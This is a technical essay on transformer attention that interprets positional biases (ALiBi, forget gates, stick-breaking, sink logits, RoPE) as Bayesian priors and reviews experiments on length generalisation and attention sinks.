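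Bianchessi and colleagues combine BAM with Scalable Softmax. If the Scalable Softmax factor multiplies the bias too, as their formula implies, it changes the priors of the heads with negative exponents. With an exponent of −0.5, a multiplier of 2.32 makes the scale α 5.4 times as large, so the head suppresses a wider stretch of nearby text. They also suggest that the learned factor can stand in for their normaliser Z, but Scalable Softmax changes the ratios between weights, which Z leaves the same because it multiplies every weight by the same number.

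### Whether attention should sharpen as texts grow

Under Bayes' rule, the weight on the evidence should not grow with the length of the text. In the task of Duranthon and colleagues, a single constant multiplier gives the exact posterior at every sequence length. More candidates should make the posterior flatter. Suppose the evidence favours a token by 6.9 nats over each of 1,000,000 equal alternatives. The token's posterior probability is 0.001, but multiplying the evidence by 2.32 gives it a weight of 0.90.

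Nakanishi's learned multipliers nevertheless grew with length, even within the training range. One possible explanation is that token vectors late in a text have gathered more context, so their content scores understate the evidence. Another is that an average over a thousand weak candidates is of little use to the next layer, even when it is the correct posterior average. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

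Theoretical estimates of the growth rate also differ. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, find a critical multiplier of log n in a simplified model. Slower growth makes all tokens collapse to a single direction, while faster growth makes each token attend only to itself. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) instead finds n^(2/(d−1)) for keys scattered at random over a sphere in d dimensions. As n grows, more keys land close to the query, and the multiplier has to grow to separate them. With d = 128, going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 tokens raises this multiplier by only 12%, while log n doubles.

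Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain such disagreements by counting how many competitors lie within any given gap of the highest score. Different counts lead to multipliers that grow as √(log n), log n or (log n)². Equal distractors give log n because they all sit at the same gap below the highest score. If the scores are independent normal variables, the highest ones are close together and far above the average, and √(log n) is enough. A positional bias also changes the count, because it pushes most of the distant tokens well below the maximum.

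Scaling by log n also sharpens attention to near and distant tokens alike. Anson, Wang and Aitchison (2025), in *Scale-invariant attention*, point out that the 100 nearest tokens then still lose most of their share as the text grows. They aim for roughly equal total attention at distances of 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on. For content scores that behave like independent standard normal variables, they derive a multiplier a(t) and a bias m(t):

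a(t)² = 1 + 2 log(1 + t/10)

m(t) = −2 log(1 + t/10)

Exponentiating the bias gives a power law with an exponent of about 2, but the expected unnormalised attention falls more slowly, as 1/(1 + t/10) at distance t. This is because the multiplier grows with distance, making high content scores more extreme, and exponentiation gives those scores disproportionate weight. At distance 1,000, the bias is −9.2 nats and the multiplier is 3.2, so a content score of 2.9 offsets the penalty. In models with 162 million parameters, the method improved loss on texts at least 16 times longer than those in training. However, it fails the additivity test because the multiplier depends on distance, and the exponentiated bias gives the unnormalised attention only for tokens whose content score is zero.

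### Changing temperatures and slopes after training

Researchers have also changed these numbers in trained models, which shows how the rest of the network responds to a different balance. The effect of temperature is easiest to isolate in a model without positional encoding, because the implied prior is uniform at any temperature and only the weight of the evidence changes. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, trained such a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 2,048-token texts. On books, its perplexity rose from 14.6 at about 2,000 tokens to 327 at 4,000. Multiplying all the attention scores by 1.2 lowered the perplexity at 4,000 tokens to 16.0 and raised it at about 2,000 tokens only to 15.0.

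Longer texts needed larger factors, about 1.5 at four times the training length and 1.8 at eight times. Growth as log n would give factors of 1.09, 1.18 and 1.27 at two, four and eight times the training length. Growth as (log n)² would give 1.19, 1.40 and 1.62, which are closer to the factors needed. However, a factor of 1.8 doubled perplexity at the training length.

Wang and colleagues then fitted a separate factor for each of the 704 heads, using at most 0.03% as much text as pretraining. Factors fitted at 8,000 tokens gave a perplexity of 21.1 at that length, compared with 45.3 for a uniform factor of 1.5. Within a layer, heads with more concentrated attention received larger factors. In a comparable model with rotary embeddings, no uniform factor between 0.8 and 1.4 extended the usable length.

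T5's learned biases make the effect of temperature harder to interpret. In *Attention Alignment and Flexible Positional Embeddings Improve Transformer Length Extrapolation*, Chi, Fan and Rudnicky (2023) lowered the temperature of the whole logit, including the bias, until the average maximum attention weight in a long text matched its value at 512 tokens. Average accuracy on retrieval tasks of around 15,000 tokens rose from 76 to 92 for the large version of Flan-T5, and from 87 to 93 for the next size up. Matching the entropy of the weights instead lowered the large version's accuracy from 76 to 48.

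On questions over 30 documents, the larger of the two models gained 6.0 points when the answer was in the tenth document but only 0.9 when it was in the last. This fits the idea that competition most affects the middle of a text, which has many candidates on both sides. But the lower temperature also steepened every head's prior. For the earlier T5 head with a 5-nat penalty beyond distance 112, a temperature of 0.8 cuts the distant tokens' share of the prior at 16,384 tokens from 49% to 22%. In heads that favour distant text, that share rises instead. The experiment can't separate the improvement due to the evidence from the improvement due to the priors.

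Changing ALiBi's slopes changes the prior but not the content multiplier. In *Position Interpolation Improves ALiBi Extrapolation*, Al-Khateeb, Dey and colleagues (2023) multiplied all slopes by the training length divided by the new length, with no further training. At twice the training length, a slope of 1/256 becomes 1/512. A target 10,000 tokens back then needs a content-score lead of 25.8 nats to get half the attention weight, down from 44.6. A steep head's prior on the query's own token also drops, from 0.39 to 0.22.

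BTLM-3B and MPT-7B, two models trained on sequences of 8,000 tokens, normally kept low perplexity up to 9,000 or 10,000 tokens, but with the flatter slopes they kept it up to at least 16,000. BTLM's ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, rose from 7.3 to 16.6 on meeting transcripts and from 8.1 to 14.7 on government reports. Retrieval also improved, both for the first topic in a conversation and for a single line in a document, although line retrieval still got worse with length.

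The original slopes' failure needs an explanation, because even a slope of 1/256 gives tokens 8,000 places back almost no prior probability. Al-Khateeb and colleagues attribute the failure to attention scores below the range seen in training. Such scores could matter for heads that rely on the first token of the text. With a slope of 1/256, that token's penalty is about 31 nats at the end of an 8,000-token text and 63 at the end of one twice as long. Halving the slope brings the penalty in the longer text back to about 31 nats, which is within the range seen in training.

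Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, reports that in four BLOOM models, between 31% and 44% of the heads put most of their weight on the first token. Schallon attributes this to the steepest distance penalties, but in the 16-head models the affected heads have slopes from 1/32 to 1/256. These are the flattest slopes in each layer, so the priors of these heads penalise the first token least.

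Schallon randomly reinitialized the query, key and value matrices of 108 of these heads in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, then retrained the heads with their slopes unchanged and almost everything else frozen. All 108 stopped putting most of their weight on the first token, so the slopes had allowed that concentration without forcing it. It is less clear whether retraining improved the model. Retraining on ordinary web text lowered perplexity on held-out web text from 32.4 to 29.3 but raised it from 21.5 to 29.6 on a separate set of 12 prompts.

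### Why several heads do not form one mixture

Each head in a layer with eight ALiBi slopes has its own exponential prior. If no content score favours any token, each head's weights equal its prior, and the layer behaves almost as if it had a single prior that mixes the eight exponentials. The average of the eight priors falls by a factor of 12 between distances 10 and 100, close to the factor of 10 for a 1/t power law. Beyond a few hundred tokens, it falls much faster than 1/t because no head has a slope below 1/256.

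Once there is evidence, a true mixture behaves differently. Suppose the source's position follows the prior of head h with probability ρ(h), and all heads share the same likelihoods. Let M(h) be the average likelihood of the query under head h's prior. Bayes' rule then gives

P(J = j | q) = Σ r(h) w(j, h), with r(h) = ρ(h) M(h) / Σ ρ(g) M(g)

where w(j, h) is head h's weight on token j and both sums run over the heads. The posterior is a weighted average of the heads' attention weights, but the average favours the heads whose priors agree with the evidence.

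For example, suppose one head gives a near token a prior of 0.99 and a far token 0.01, while another gives each 0.5. The query is 100 times as likely if the far token is the source. The heads then give the far token weights of 0.50 and 0.99, which average 0.75. An equal mixture of the two priors gives the far token a posterior of 0.97, because the second head's prior fits the evidence much better and receives 96% of the posterior weight.

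Multi-head attention discards the numbers needed for this correction. Each head divides by its own denominator, so its weights sum to one whether or not its prior fits the query. The layer then multiplies each head's output by a learned matrix that is the same for every query, and adds the results. For the sum to act as a mixture posterior, several conditions would have to hold:

- The heads have the same content scores, up to a constant for each query, and those scores are valid log likelihoods for the same source token.
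- A token contributes the same vector through every head's value and output matrices, apart from that head's share in the mixture.
- The shares equal r(h), and so change from query to query.

Fixed shares satisfy the last condition if M(h) is the same for every head, as it is when the content favours no token. They also give the right answer when the evidence is so strong that every head selects the same token, but they are generally wrong between these extremes. A single softmax over all head-token pairs would produce the correct shares if each head's biases were first normalised into log probabilities. With raw ALiBi biases, the head with slope 1/256 would have about 100 times the prior weight of the head with slope 1/2, because its exponentiated biases have a larger sum.

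One head may attend to the noun a pronoun refers to while another attends to the previous word, so a mixture of their attention distributions often doesn't describe a common source. Heads that extract different information can be useful because the layer doesn't merge them into a single distribution over tokens.

Stacking layers moves the model still further from a single prior, as in the earlier example of two layers with uniform priors. If each layer's head has a slope of 1/2 instead, the distance from which information reaches the query in a long text is the sum of two geometrically distributed distances. The combined weights peak one token before the query, although each layer's prior peaks at the query itself. The query's own token contributes 0.15 of the result, the token before it 0.19, and the one before that 0.17.

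A later head also computes its content scores from vectors that earlier heads have mixed. Wang and colleagues suspect this is why increasing the multiplier along the text worked no better than using one factor everywhere. If early tokens attend too broadly, their mixed vectors may make it harder for later heads to concentrate their attention. Schallon's experiment shows the dependence more directly. In the version trained on a curated set of texts, 76 of about 200 untouched heads changed their average weight on the first token by more than 0.05. Their matrices and slopes stayed the same, so the change came from the vectors they received.

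## Biases computed from the text, and the option of attending to nothing

The biases described so far depend only on the tokens' positions. A head with such a bias gives a token 100 places back the same prior whether the text in between continues a single sentence or starts a new document. Some newer designs compute the bias from the text itself, and some also let a head assign part of its probability to no token.

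### Forget gates

Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Transformer*, gave each attention head a forget gate like those in recurrent models. At every position l, the head computes a number between 0 and 1 from the token's vector x(l):

f(l) = σ(w·x(l) + a)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and training sets the vector w and the number a. For a query at position i, the bias on an earlier token at position j is the sum of the log gates since then:

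b(j) = log f(j+1) + log f(j+2) + … + log f(i)

The query's own token has a bias of zero. If every gate in a head equals exp(−m), the logarithms of the gates sum to −m(i − j), so ALiBi is the special case in which the gates do not depend on the text.

Exponentiating the bias turns the sum of log gates into a product of gates. We can read 1 − f(l) as the probability that a break in relevance falls just before token l, and the product as the probability that no break separates token j from the query. ALiBi corresponds to a constant rate of breaks, while gates let the rate vary. Suppose the token 10 places back is the first word of a new chapter and has a gate of 0.05, and every later token has a gate of 0.99. The probability of no break before the query is then 0.90 for that word and 0.045 for the word before it. In an ALiBi head with a slope of 0.01, the two values would differ by only 1%.

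Lin and colleagues compute the biases efficiently by keeping a running total of the log gates, C, so that b(j) = C(i) − C(j). C(i) is the same for every candidate token, so it cancels in the softmax. The prior odds between two earlier tokens therefore depend only on the gates between them, and later text can't change those odds. Log gates are never positive, so −C(j) never decreases with position, and the prior never favours an earlier token over a later one. If a contract defines its terms on the first page, for example, those definitions can at best get the same prior weight as later text.

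As with Chedid's key-dependent prior, a bias that depends on the text can still be a prior if it does not depend on the query. Forget gates nearly meet this condition. The head computes the gates of earlier tokens before the query, and a token's own gate doesn't enter its own bias. The exception is the current token's gate, f(i), which is computed from the same vector as the query and shifts the odds between the current token and all earlier ones. The odds among the earlier tokens don't depend on the query. The gates therefore define a prior conditional on the text, so no single curve over distance describes it.

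### What the gates improved

The main models had 760 million parameters and trained on 48 billion tokens in contexts of 16,384 tokens. Lin and colleagues compared them with transformers that use rotary embeddings. They used two designs, a standard one based on LLaMA and a "Pro" one with several additions, such as mixing each key and value with those of the previous token. In both designs, the gated model had lower loss within and beyond the training length. The table shows how much the gates contribute in smaller models with 360 million parameters, measured by perplexity at 16,384 tokens.

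| Source of position information besides the mask | LLaMA design | Pro design |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.30 | 7.40 |
| Rotary embeddings | 7.49 | 6.82 |
| Forget gates | 7.25 | 6.62 |
| Both | 7.19 | 6.63 |

Once a model has gates, rotary embeddings add little or nothing. When neither design has gates or rotary embeddings, the Pro design does much better than the LLaMA design, perhaps because mixing in the previous token's key and value gives it some information about order.

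In the comparison most relevant to interpreting the bias as a prior, Lin and colleagues kept the formula but replaced the text-dependent gates with one learned constant per head, and then with fixed constants, which reproduces ALiBi. Gates computed from the text gave the lowest loss in both designs, so how far back a head should attend evidently depends on the text as well as on distance. Constant gates also needed careful starting values. When all heads started at 0.5, a slope of 0.69 nats per token, the models performed extremely poorly, whereas text-dependent gates trained well from a starting bias of zero.

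A prior that only ever favours recent text did not harm retrieval within the training length. The gated models found a sentence hidden in a long document almost perfectly, while three recurrent models, Mamba-2, HGRN2 and DeltaNet, did poorly. Some gated heads decayed quickly and others barely decayed, so the model could keep old text available when it was useful. On LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, gated and rotary models were about equal overall but differed widely on some tasks. The gated models scored 63.5 and 61.5 on question classification, against 55.0 and 51.5 for the rotary models. On completing code within a repository, they scored 9.1 and 8.1, against 14.3 and 14.1. The gated models may have done worse on code because it often relies on definitions made far away, but no experiment tested this.

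The advantage in loss grew with the training context length and shrank as models got larger. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models handle long contexts better and so benefit less from forgetting. Retrieval beyond the training length varied with the learning rate and often got worse with more training. It is therefore uncertain whether the gates would help a model of current commercial size.

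### Searching backwards from the query

Stick-breaking attention replaces the softmax with a search that starts at the token just before the query and moves backwards. The name comes from a way of building a probability distribution by breaking pieces off a stick of length one. *ModuleFormer* (2023) used this mechanism to read from the latest token that matches the query, and Tan, Courville and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Stick-Breaking Attention*, studied it in larger models. The head turns each content score into a stopping probability, β(j) = σ(s(j)), and the weight on token j is

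w(j) = β(j) × Π (1 − β(k))

where the product runs over all tokens k between j and the query. The weight is the probability that the search passes every nearer token and stops at j.

If two tokens have equal content scores, a softmax without a bias gives each of them half the weight, whatever the scores are. With stick-breaking, if both scores are 3, the nearer token gets 0.95 and the farther one 0.05. If both scores are −3, the weights are 0.047 and 0.045, and the remaining 0.91 goes to neither. The preference for the nearer token is strong only when that token is a good match. Adding a constant to all the scores therefore changes the weights, which never happens in a softmax.

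The search has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose that each token is relevant with prior probability p, independently of the others, and that the source is the most recent relevant token. Before the query is seen, the distance to the source has a geometric distribution, as in ALiBi. The query provides separate evidence about each token. If s(j) is the log-odds that token j is relevant given that evidence, w(j) is the exact posterior probability that j is the source. If s(j) is −5.54 for every token, the weights decay with distance at the same rate as with ALiBi's flattest slope, 1/256.

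In this model, the prior is partly in the general level of the scores, because each log-odds includes the prior log-odds of relevance, and partly in the rule that selects the latest relevant token. We therefore can't remove it from the logit as a separate term. In logarithmic form, every nearer token k lowers the log weight of token j by log(1 + exp(s(k))). Tan and colleagues compare this with ALiBi, where every step subtracts a fixed m. Here a token's penalty depends on the query and on the contents of the tokens after it, so stick-breaking fails both the additivity test and the requirement that the positional part be independent of the query.

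These dependencies also mean that tokens farther back than the target have no effect on its weight, however many there are. But if there are many nearer tokens, they need very low scores for the search to reach the target. With a target score of 3 and 1,000 nearer tokens at −10, the target gets 0.91 of the weight. With the nearer tokens at −5, it gets only 0.001, because 1,000 small chances of stopping add up. A softmax without a bias would still give the target 0.75 in the second case.

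Tan and colleagues tested the mechanism on a task in which variables receive new values and the model must recall the latest one. Two-layer models with softmax and rotary embeddings handled up to 128 variable-value pairs, while those with stick-breaking handled 192, the largest number tested. The task rewards the preference that stick-breaking builds in, so the result is weak evidence about text in general. Language modelling is a fairer test. Among 3-billion-parameter models trained on the same data, the stick-breaking model had a perplexity of 10.8 on Wikipedia text, compared with 11.3 for softmax with rotary embeddings, and averaged 64.1 on standard benchmarks, compared with 63.3. At 1 billion parameters, training throughput was 29% lower with stick-breaking than with optimised softmax attention.

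In models with about 350 million parameters, stick-breaking's loss kept falling as the test context grew to 64,000 tokens, and the method beat ALiBi, FIRE and rotary embeddings. ALiBi extrapolated better than FIRE in this comparison, but Li and colleagues found the opposite, so the ranking of distance biases seems to depend on the training set-up.

### Attention sinks as a default

Under stick-breaking, the weights can add up to less than one. Softmax weights can't, so an ordinary head has to put its full weight somewhere even if nothing in the text is relevant. In many trained heads, an attention sink receives most of it. This is a token, usually the first, that gets much attention whatever its content. In Llama 3.1 405B, the first token takes almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

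Litman and Guo derive sinks from their account of attention as a compromise between scores and a prior. Let ω be the difference between the highest and lowest content scores for a query, and π(j) the implied prior on token j. Litman and Guo prove that

π(j) exp(−ω) ≤ w(j) ≤ π(j) exp(ω)

If the content scores all lie within 0.1 nats of each other, every weight is within about 10% of its prior. A head with nearly flat content scores therefore stays close to its prior, and if the prior peaks at one token, that token gets the most weight by default. In a GOAT model with 125 million parameters, the attention sink's weight fell smoothly from nearly one to nearly zero as the content scores spread out. In a rotary model, the sink's weight fell only partway.

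A peak of fixed height becomes too low when the context is long enough. If the peak's log prior is δ above that of every other token and the content scores are flat, the other n − 1 tokens receive at most (n − 1)/(exp(δ) + n − 1) of the weight. With δ = 10, this limit is 4% for 1,000 tokens but 82% for 100,000. Litman and Guo note that δ must grow with the logarithm of the length to keep the default stable.

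The theorem describes how a default works once the prior has a peak, but most language models have no positional bias that favours the first token. If their content scores were flat, their weights would be uniform, so their sinks must come from the query-key product. Litman and Guo propose that the first token acquires a key with a large norm. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), however, reports that the first token's keys and values had much smaller norms than those of other tokens. The key pointed in nearly the same direction as the queries, which was enough to produce high scores. The study concludes that the key acts as a bias, which supports the general idea of a default but not the mechanism that Litman and Guo propose.

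If we count this nearly constant score as part of the prior, the prior is badly calibrated, because the first token is often just a start-of-text marker and has no information that would make it the right source for most queries.

### Reading nothing by reading the first token

A more convincing explanation is that the sink lets a head do almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to the start marker otherwise. In their example, the apostrophe had the largest value vector of any token and the start marker had the smallest, so when the head puts nearly all its weight on the start marker, it adds very little to the current token's representation.

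Barbero and colleagues also explain why a model needs inactive heads. Every layer of attention mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing over many layers makes the tokens' representations hard to tell apart. To test this in Gemma 7B, they changed one word of a prompt, for instance "greatest" to "best", and measured the effect on the other tokens' representations. The effect was much larger when they removed the start marker. If their explanation is right, sinks should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer contexts. They found the first pattern in the Llama 3.1 family and the second in their own training runs. About 80% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B had strong sinks, meaning an average weight of at least 0.3 on the first token.

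*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) traces the effect to normalisation. It proves that, on tasks where a model must act only at a trigger token, a softmax head with low loss needs a strong sink at every other position. Single-layer models trained on such a task gave the first token nearly all the weight at those positions. Models with ReLU attention, whose weights need not add up to one, were about as accurate but gave the first token almost no weight. The proof shows that a sink can arise even when the first token isn't useful, but it covers only simple tasks, so other causes may contribute in large models.

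### A hypothesis that no token is relevant

Some models make this option explicit. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned number in the softmax denominator of every head, which lets the head attend to no token. With a sink logit η, the weights become

w(j) = exp(s(j) + b(j)) / [exp(η) + Σ exp(s(k) + b(k))]

A share of the attention, equal to exp(η) divided by the whole denominator, goes to no token. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards this share without rescaling the other weights, so the weights on the text add up to less than one. The result is the same as adding an imaginary token with a logit of η and a value vector of zero.

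*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that a head with a sink logit η equals an ordinary softmax head whose output is multiplied by σ(Λ − η), where Λ is the log-sum-exp of the token logits. The sink logit therefore changes the size of the head's output but not the relative weights of the tokens. The same algebra applies to a first-token sink in ordinary attention, with that token's logit in place of η. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives gates of this kind for both types of head.

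In Bayesian terms, the source token J gains one more possible value, "none". The log-odds of token j against "none" are

s(j) + b(j) − η = log [P(J = j) / P(J = none)] + log [p(q | J = j) / p(q | J = none)]

If b and η hold the log priors, the content score must be the log likelihood ratio between "j is the source" and "there is no source". In an ordinary softmax, the score only has to be correct up to a constant shared by all the tokens, because that constant cancels. With a sink logit, such a constant shifts weight between "none" and the text. A content score of zero then means that the query is equally likely whether token j is the source or there is no source.

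The earlier example has three tokens at distances 0, 1 and 4, with biases of 0, −0.5 and −2. Adding a sink logit of 2 gives "none" a prior probability of 0.81. The table gives the weights for three queries: one that matches nothing, the original one, and one that strongly matches the most distant token.

| Content scores | Weights without the option | Weights with the option | Weight on "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
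| −1, −1, −1 | 0.57, 0.35, 0.08 | 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.92 |
| 0, 1, 3 | 0.19, 0.31, 0.51 | 0.08, 0.13, 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 0, 1, 7 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.94 | 0.05 |

For the first query, the ordinary head returns an average of three irrelevant tokens, weighted by its distance prior. With the option of attending to nothing, its output shrinks to 8% of that average. For the third query, the option makes little difference.

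The prior probability that a fixed sink logit η gives to "none" falls as the number of visible tokens grows. In gpt-oss, half the layers can attend only to the nearest 128 tokens, while the others can attend to up to 131,072. The models use rotary embeddings, so there is no additive distance bias. If η is 5 and the content scores are zero, "none" has a prior of 0.54 in a full window of 128 tokens and 0.001 in a full context of 131,072. This drop is reasonable if each additional token has the same chance of being relevant. If long texts mostly add irrelevant material, that material needs content scores well below zero for "none" to remain plausible.

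### Why first-token sinks remain

Adding an option to attend to nothing removes many first-token sinks. It should remove all of them if they only make up for the lack of that option. *Softpick* (2025) reports that 48% of heads gave the first token an average weight above 0.2 with ordinary softmax, compared with 24% with a sink logit fixed at zero and 19% with a learned one. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) similarly reports that a sink logit like that of gpt-oss absorbed most of the surplus attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. The developers left the sink logit out of their final design for this reason and because it added parameters and complexity.

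One possible reason is that the two kinds of sink have nearly the same effect, so replacing one with the other would do little to reduce the training loss. But a first token's logit is the product of its key and the query, so it can rise for queries that probably have no source and fall for the rest, while the sink logit is the same for every query. Under Bayes' rule, a constant is enough only if the content scores are exact likelihood ratios, and nothing in training requires them to be. Neither set of measurements distinguishes between these explanations. In *Softpick*'s comparison, gated attention reduced the share further, to 5%.

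### Better priors than distance alone

Of these designs, forget gates improve most directly on a fixed distance bias. They keep the prior as a separate term in the logit and drop ALiBi's least plausible assumption, that old text loses relevance at the same rate everywhere. Learned sink logits remove a different faulty assumption, that every query has a relevant token in the context, and they can be added to any positional bias. Stick-breaking describes a complete inference, arguably more clearly than softmax attention does, but it has no separate prior to compare with the positions of useful tokens.

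Gates and a sink logit would also complement each other. In a softmax, gates can only move weight from some tokens to others, so a head whose gates have discounted all the earlier text puts its weight on the query's own token. With a sink logit, the head could put that weight on "none" instead, provided the query's own token also scored low.

First-token sinks fit the interpretation of positional bias as a prior only if we treat the first token as a substitute for "none". This choice changes the prior we recover from attention weights. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.80, nearby tokens 0.12 and distant tokens 0.08. Taken literally, these weights are a prior that strongly favors the start of the text. If the first token stands for "none", the prior gives a probability of 0.80 to attending to nothing and splits the rest 60/40 between nearby and distant tokens.

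## Finding the positional term inside trained models

ALiBi's bias is an explicit number that researchers can look up. Most current language models have no such number because they use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which add no bias to the attention logit. If these models' attention heads have priors over distance, researchers must estimate them from the queries and keys.

### How rotation ties position to content

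RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of components and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, so a vector of 128 components becomes 64 arrows. At position i, it turns the arrow in pair r by an angle of i·θ(r), where θ(r) is a fixed speed. Turning an arrow (x, y) by an angle α gives

(x cos α − y sin α, x sin α + y cos α)

This changes the arrow's direction but not its length. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If the query's arrow turns by iθ and the key's by jθ, the angle between them changes by (i − j)θ, so only the distance matters. Summing over the pairs gives

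logit = (1/√d) Σ |q(r)| |k(r)| cos((i − j)θ(r) + φ(r))

where φ(r) is the angle between the two arrows before rotation. With the standard speeds, which *Momentum Attention* (2026) lists, the fastest pair makes a full turn every 6.3 tokens. In a head with 128 components, the slowest pair needs about 54,000.

GOAT's prior and RoPE's logit are both sums of waves in distance. GOAT learns a height for each wave that is the same for all tokens, whereas in RoPE the height and starting angle of each wave depend on the query and key. For example, if one pair of dimensions contributes 4 nats to the RoPE logit when the query and key vectors point the same way, it contributes only 4 × cos 60° = 2 nats after moving the key further back turns them 60° apart.

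| Key's arrow | Contribution before | Contribution after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction as the query's | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Same direction, twice as long | 8 | 4 | −4 |
| Opposite direction | −4 | −2 | +2 |

The same move lowers one token's score by 2 nats and another's by 4, and raises the third's by 2, so no single bias for that distance fits all three. *Momentum Attention* calls this a multiplicative coupling, in which position modulates the similarity of contents instead of adding to it. *LLM Biases* (2026) points out that two tokens with identical keys can get different scores at different distances, and that the difference depends on their contents, which makes it hard to isolate a purely positional factor.

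*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) splits the logit into the score the two tokens would have at distance zero and the change rotation makes to that score. The split is exact, but the second part still depends on both tokens, so it isn't a prior. The paper sorts heads by the relative size of the second part. A value of zero means that distance has no effect on the logits, while a high value means only that the head can use position.

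### Four parts of a rotary score

It is more useful to split the logit around averages. We can write each query as the head's average query q̄ plus a deviation δq, and each key as the average key k̄ plus a deviation δk. If R(t) is the rotation for distance t, the product expands to

q·R(t)k = q̄·R(t)k̄ + δq·R(t)k̄ + q̄·R(t)δk + δq·R(t)δk

The first term depends only on distance, so dividing it by √d, exponentiating and normalising gives a distribution over positions. The second term depends on the query and the distance. If it varies much with distance, the head's positional preference changes from query to query. The third and fourth terms involve the individual key, and if they vary much with distance, the logit isn't additive. The last three terms can be large without causing these problems, as long as they stay nearly the same at every distance.

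*TriAttention* (2026), a method for compressing a model's stored keys and values, relies on the first term alone. Where a head's queries and keys cluster tightly around their averages, the method replaces them with those averages, which makes the logit a fixed function of distance. This function peaks at short distances for some heads and at long distances for others.

### Heads that read at a fixed distance

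In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied heads in which this approximation should work well. They searched Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for heads that give at least 0.1 of their attention, on average, to the token at a fixed distance. Using 500 long documents, each cut to 6,000 tokens, they found such heads in all three models, at distances of 0 to 4 tokens.

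Cheng and colleagues then replaced the documents with random tokens. In most of these heads, the average attention at the preferred distance stayed above half its earlier value, and it often rose. The preference therefore doesn't depend on meaningful text. It arises because nearly all of a head's queries, or nearly all of its keys, point in the same direction. In each model, averaged over these heads, a single direction accounts for more than 90% of the total squared length of the vectors in at least one of the two sets. In the first layer of Gemma and Llama, the token vectors already lie close to a common axis. In Qwen, they attribute the effect to a large constant vector that the model adds to queries and keys.

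A fixed prior needs both the keys and the queries to be nearly constant. If all keys were identical but queries varied, δk would be zero and the logit would depend only on the query and the distance. Additivity would hold, but each query could have its own positional preference. If all queries were identical but keys varied, all queries would share the same positional preferences, but distance could still affect different keys differently. Both sets must be nearly constant in length as well as direction, because doubling a key's length doubles the effect of position.

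Heads that meet both conditions have a prior but almost no evidence to combine with it. They read from a fixed address, much like the lookup Coppola describes. The Bayesian reading has more to explain in heads that respond to both position and content. For example, Barbero and colleagues studied a Gemma 7B head that attends to the previous token only if it is an apostrophe.

An additive logit can produce that behaviour, even though it looks like an interaction. Suppose a token's logit gains 6 nats if the token is an apostrophe and 6 nats if it is in the previous position, while the start marker has a logit of 9. A token that meets both conditions has a logit of 12 and gets 0.95 of the weight when competing with the start marker. A token that meets only one has a logit of 6 and gets 0.05. Researchers therefore can't tell from attention weights alone whether a head is additive, and have to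 examine the logits.

### Fitting a sum to the logits

Han and Ji (2025), in *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization*, did this for a model they identify as Llama-3.2-7B. They first approximated each head's logits by a sum of three terms:

logit(i, j) ≈ a(i − j) + b(i) + c(j)

A sum of three terms approximates the attention logits. One term depends on the distance between the query and the key, one on the query's position in the text, and one on the key's position. The sum had a correlation of 0.865 with the actual logits.

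This fit comes closest to testing for a fixed prior, because a is a single curve for all queries. But the correlation also includes the contribution of b(i), which is the same for every candidate token and so cancels in the softmax. The fit also can't determine the slope of a, because adding λ(i − j) to a, subtracting λi from b and adding λj to c leaves every sum unchanged. A recency bias like ALiBi's is therefore indistinguishable from key scores that rise steadily along the text.

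Han and Ji's second test avoids both problems. With RoPE, one can calculate the logit a key would have at any distance, not only its real one. They took one query, calculated the logit for every key at every distance, and approximated each entry in the resulting table as the sum of one number for the distance and one for the key. Because the table is complete, the best-fitting number for a distance is the average logit over all keys at that distance, up to a constant. The fit had a correlation of 0.947.

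They also derived a formula for the two parts from the structure of the queries and keys, and its correlation with the original logits was 0.959. No additive formula can fit a table better than a least-squares fit to that table, so this formula's higher score must come from a different set of logits.

In the second test and the formula, the approximation has the form

logit ≈ f(q, i − j) + g(q, k)

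In the false-distance fit, distance and key contribute separately for any one query, but the positional part f can vary with the query, so the fit doesn't show that f is the same for every query. The three-way fit uses one distance curve for all queries and leaves 25% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10% for the false-distance fit. Some of this gap may come from positional preferences that change with the query. But the three-way fit also requires each key's score to be the same for all queries, so we can't attribute the whole gap to position.

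### What a correlation of 0.947 leaves out

Attention depends on exponentials of logits, so the small errors in logits that remain at a correlation of 0.947 become large errors in odds. The unexplained share of the variance is one minus the square of the correlation, and the typical error is the standard deviation of the logits times the square root of that share. The table assumes a standard deviation of 5 nats.

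| Fit | Correlation | Unexplained variance | Typical error (nats) | Factor in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, query and key | 0.865 | 25% | 2.5 | 12 |
| False distances, fixed query | 0.947 | 10% | 1.6 | 5 |
| Derived formula | 0.959 | 8% | 1.4 | 4 |

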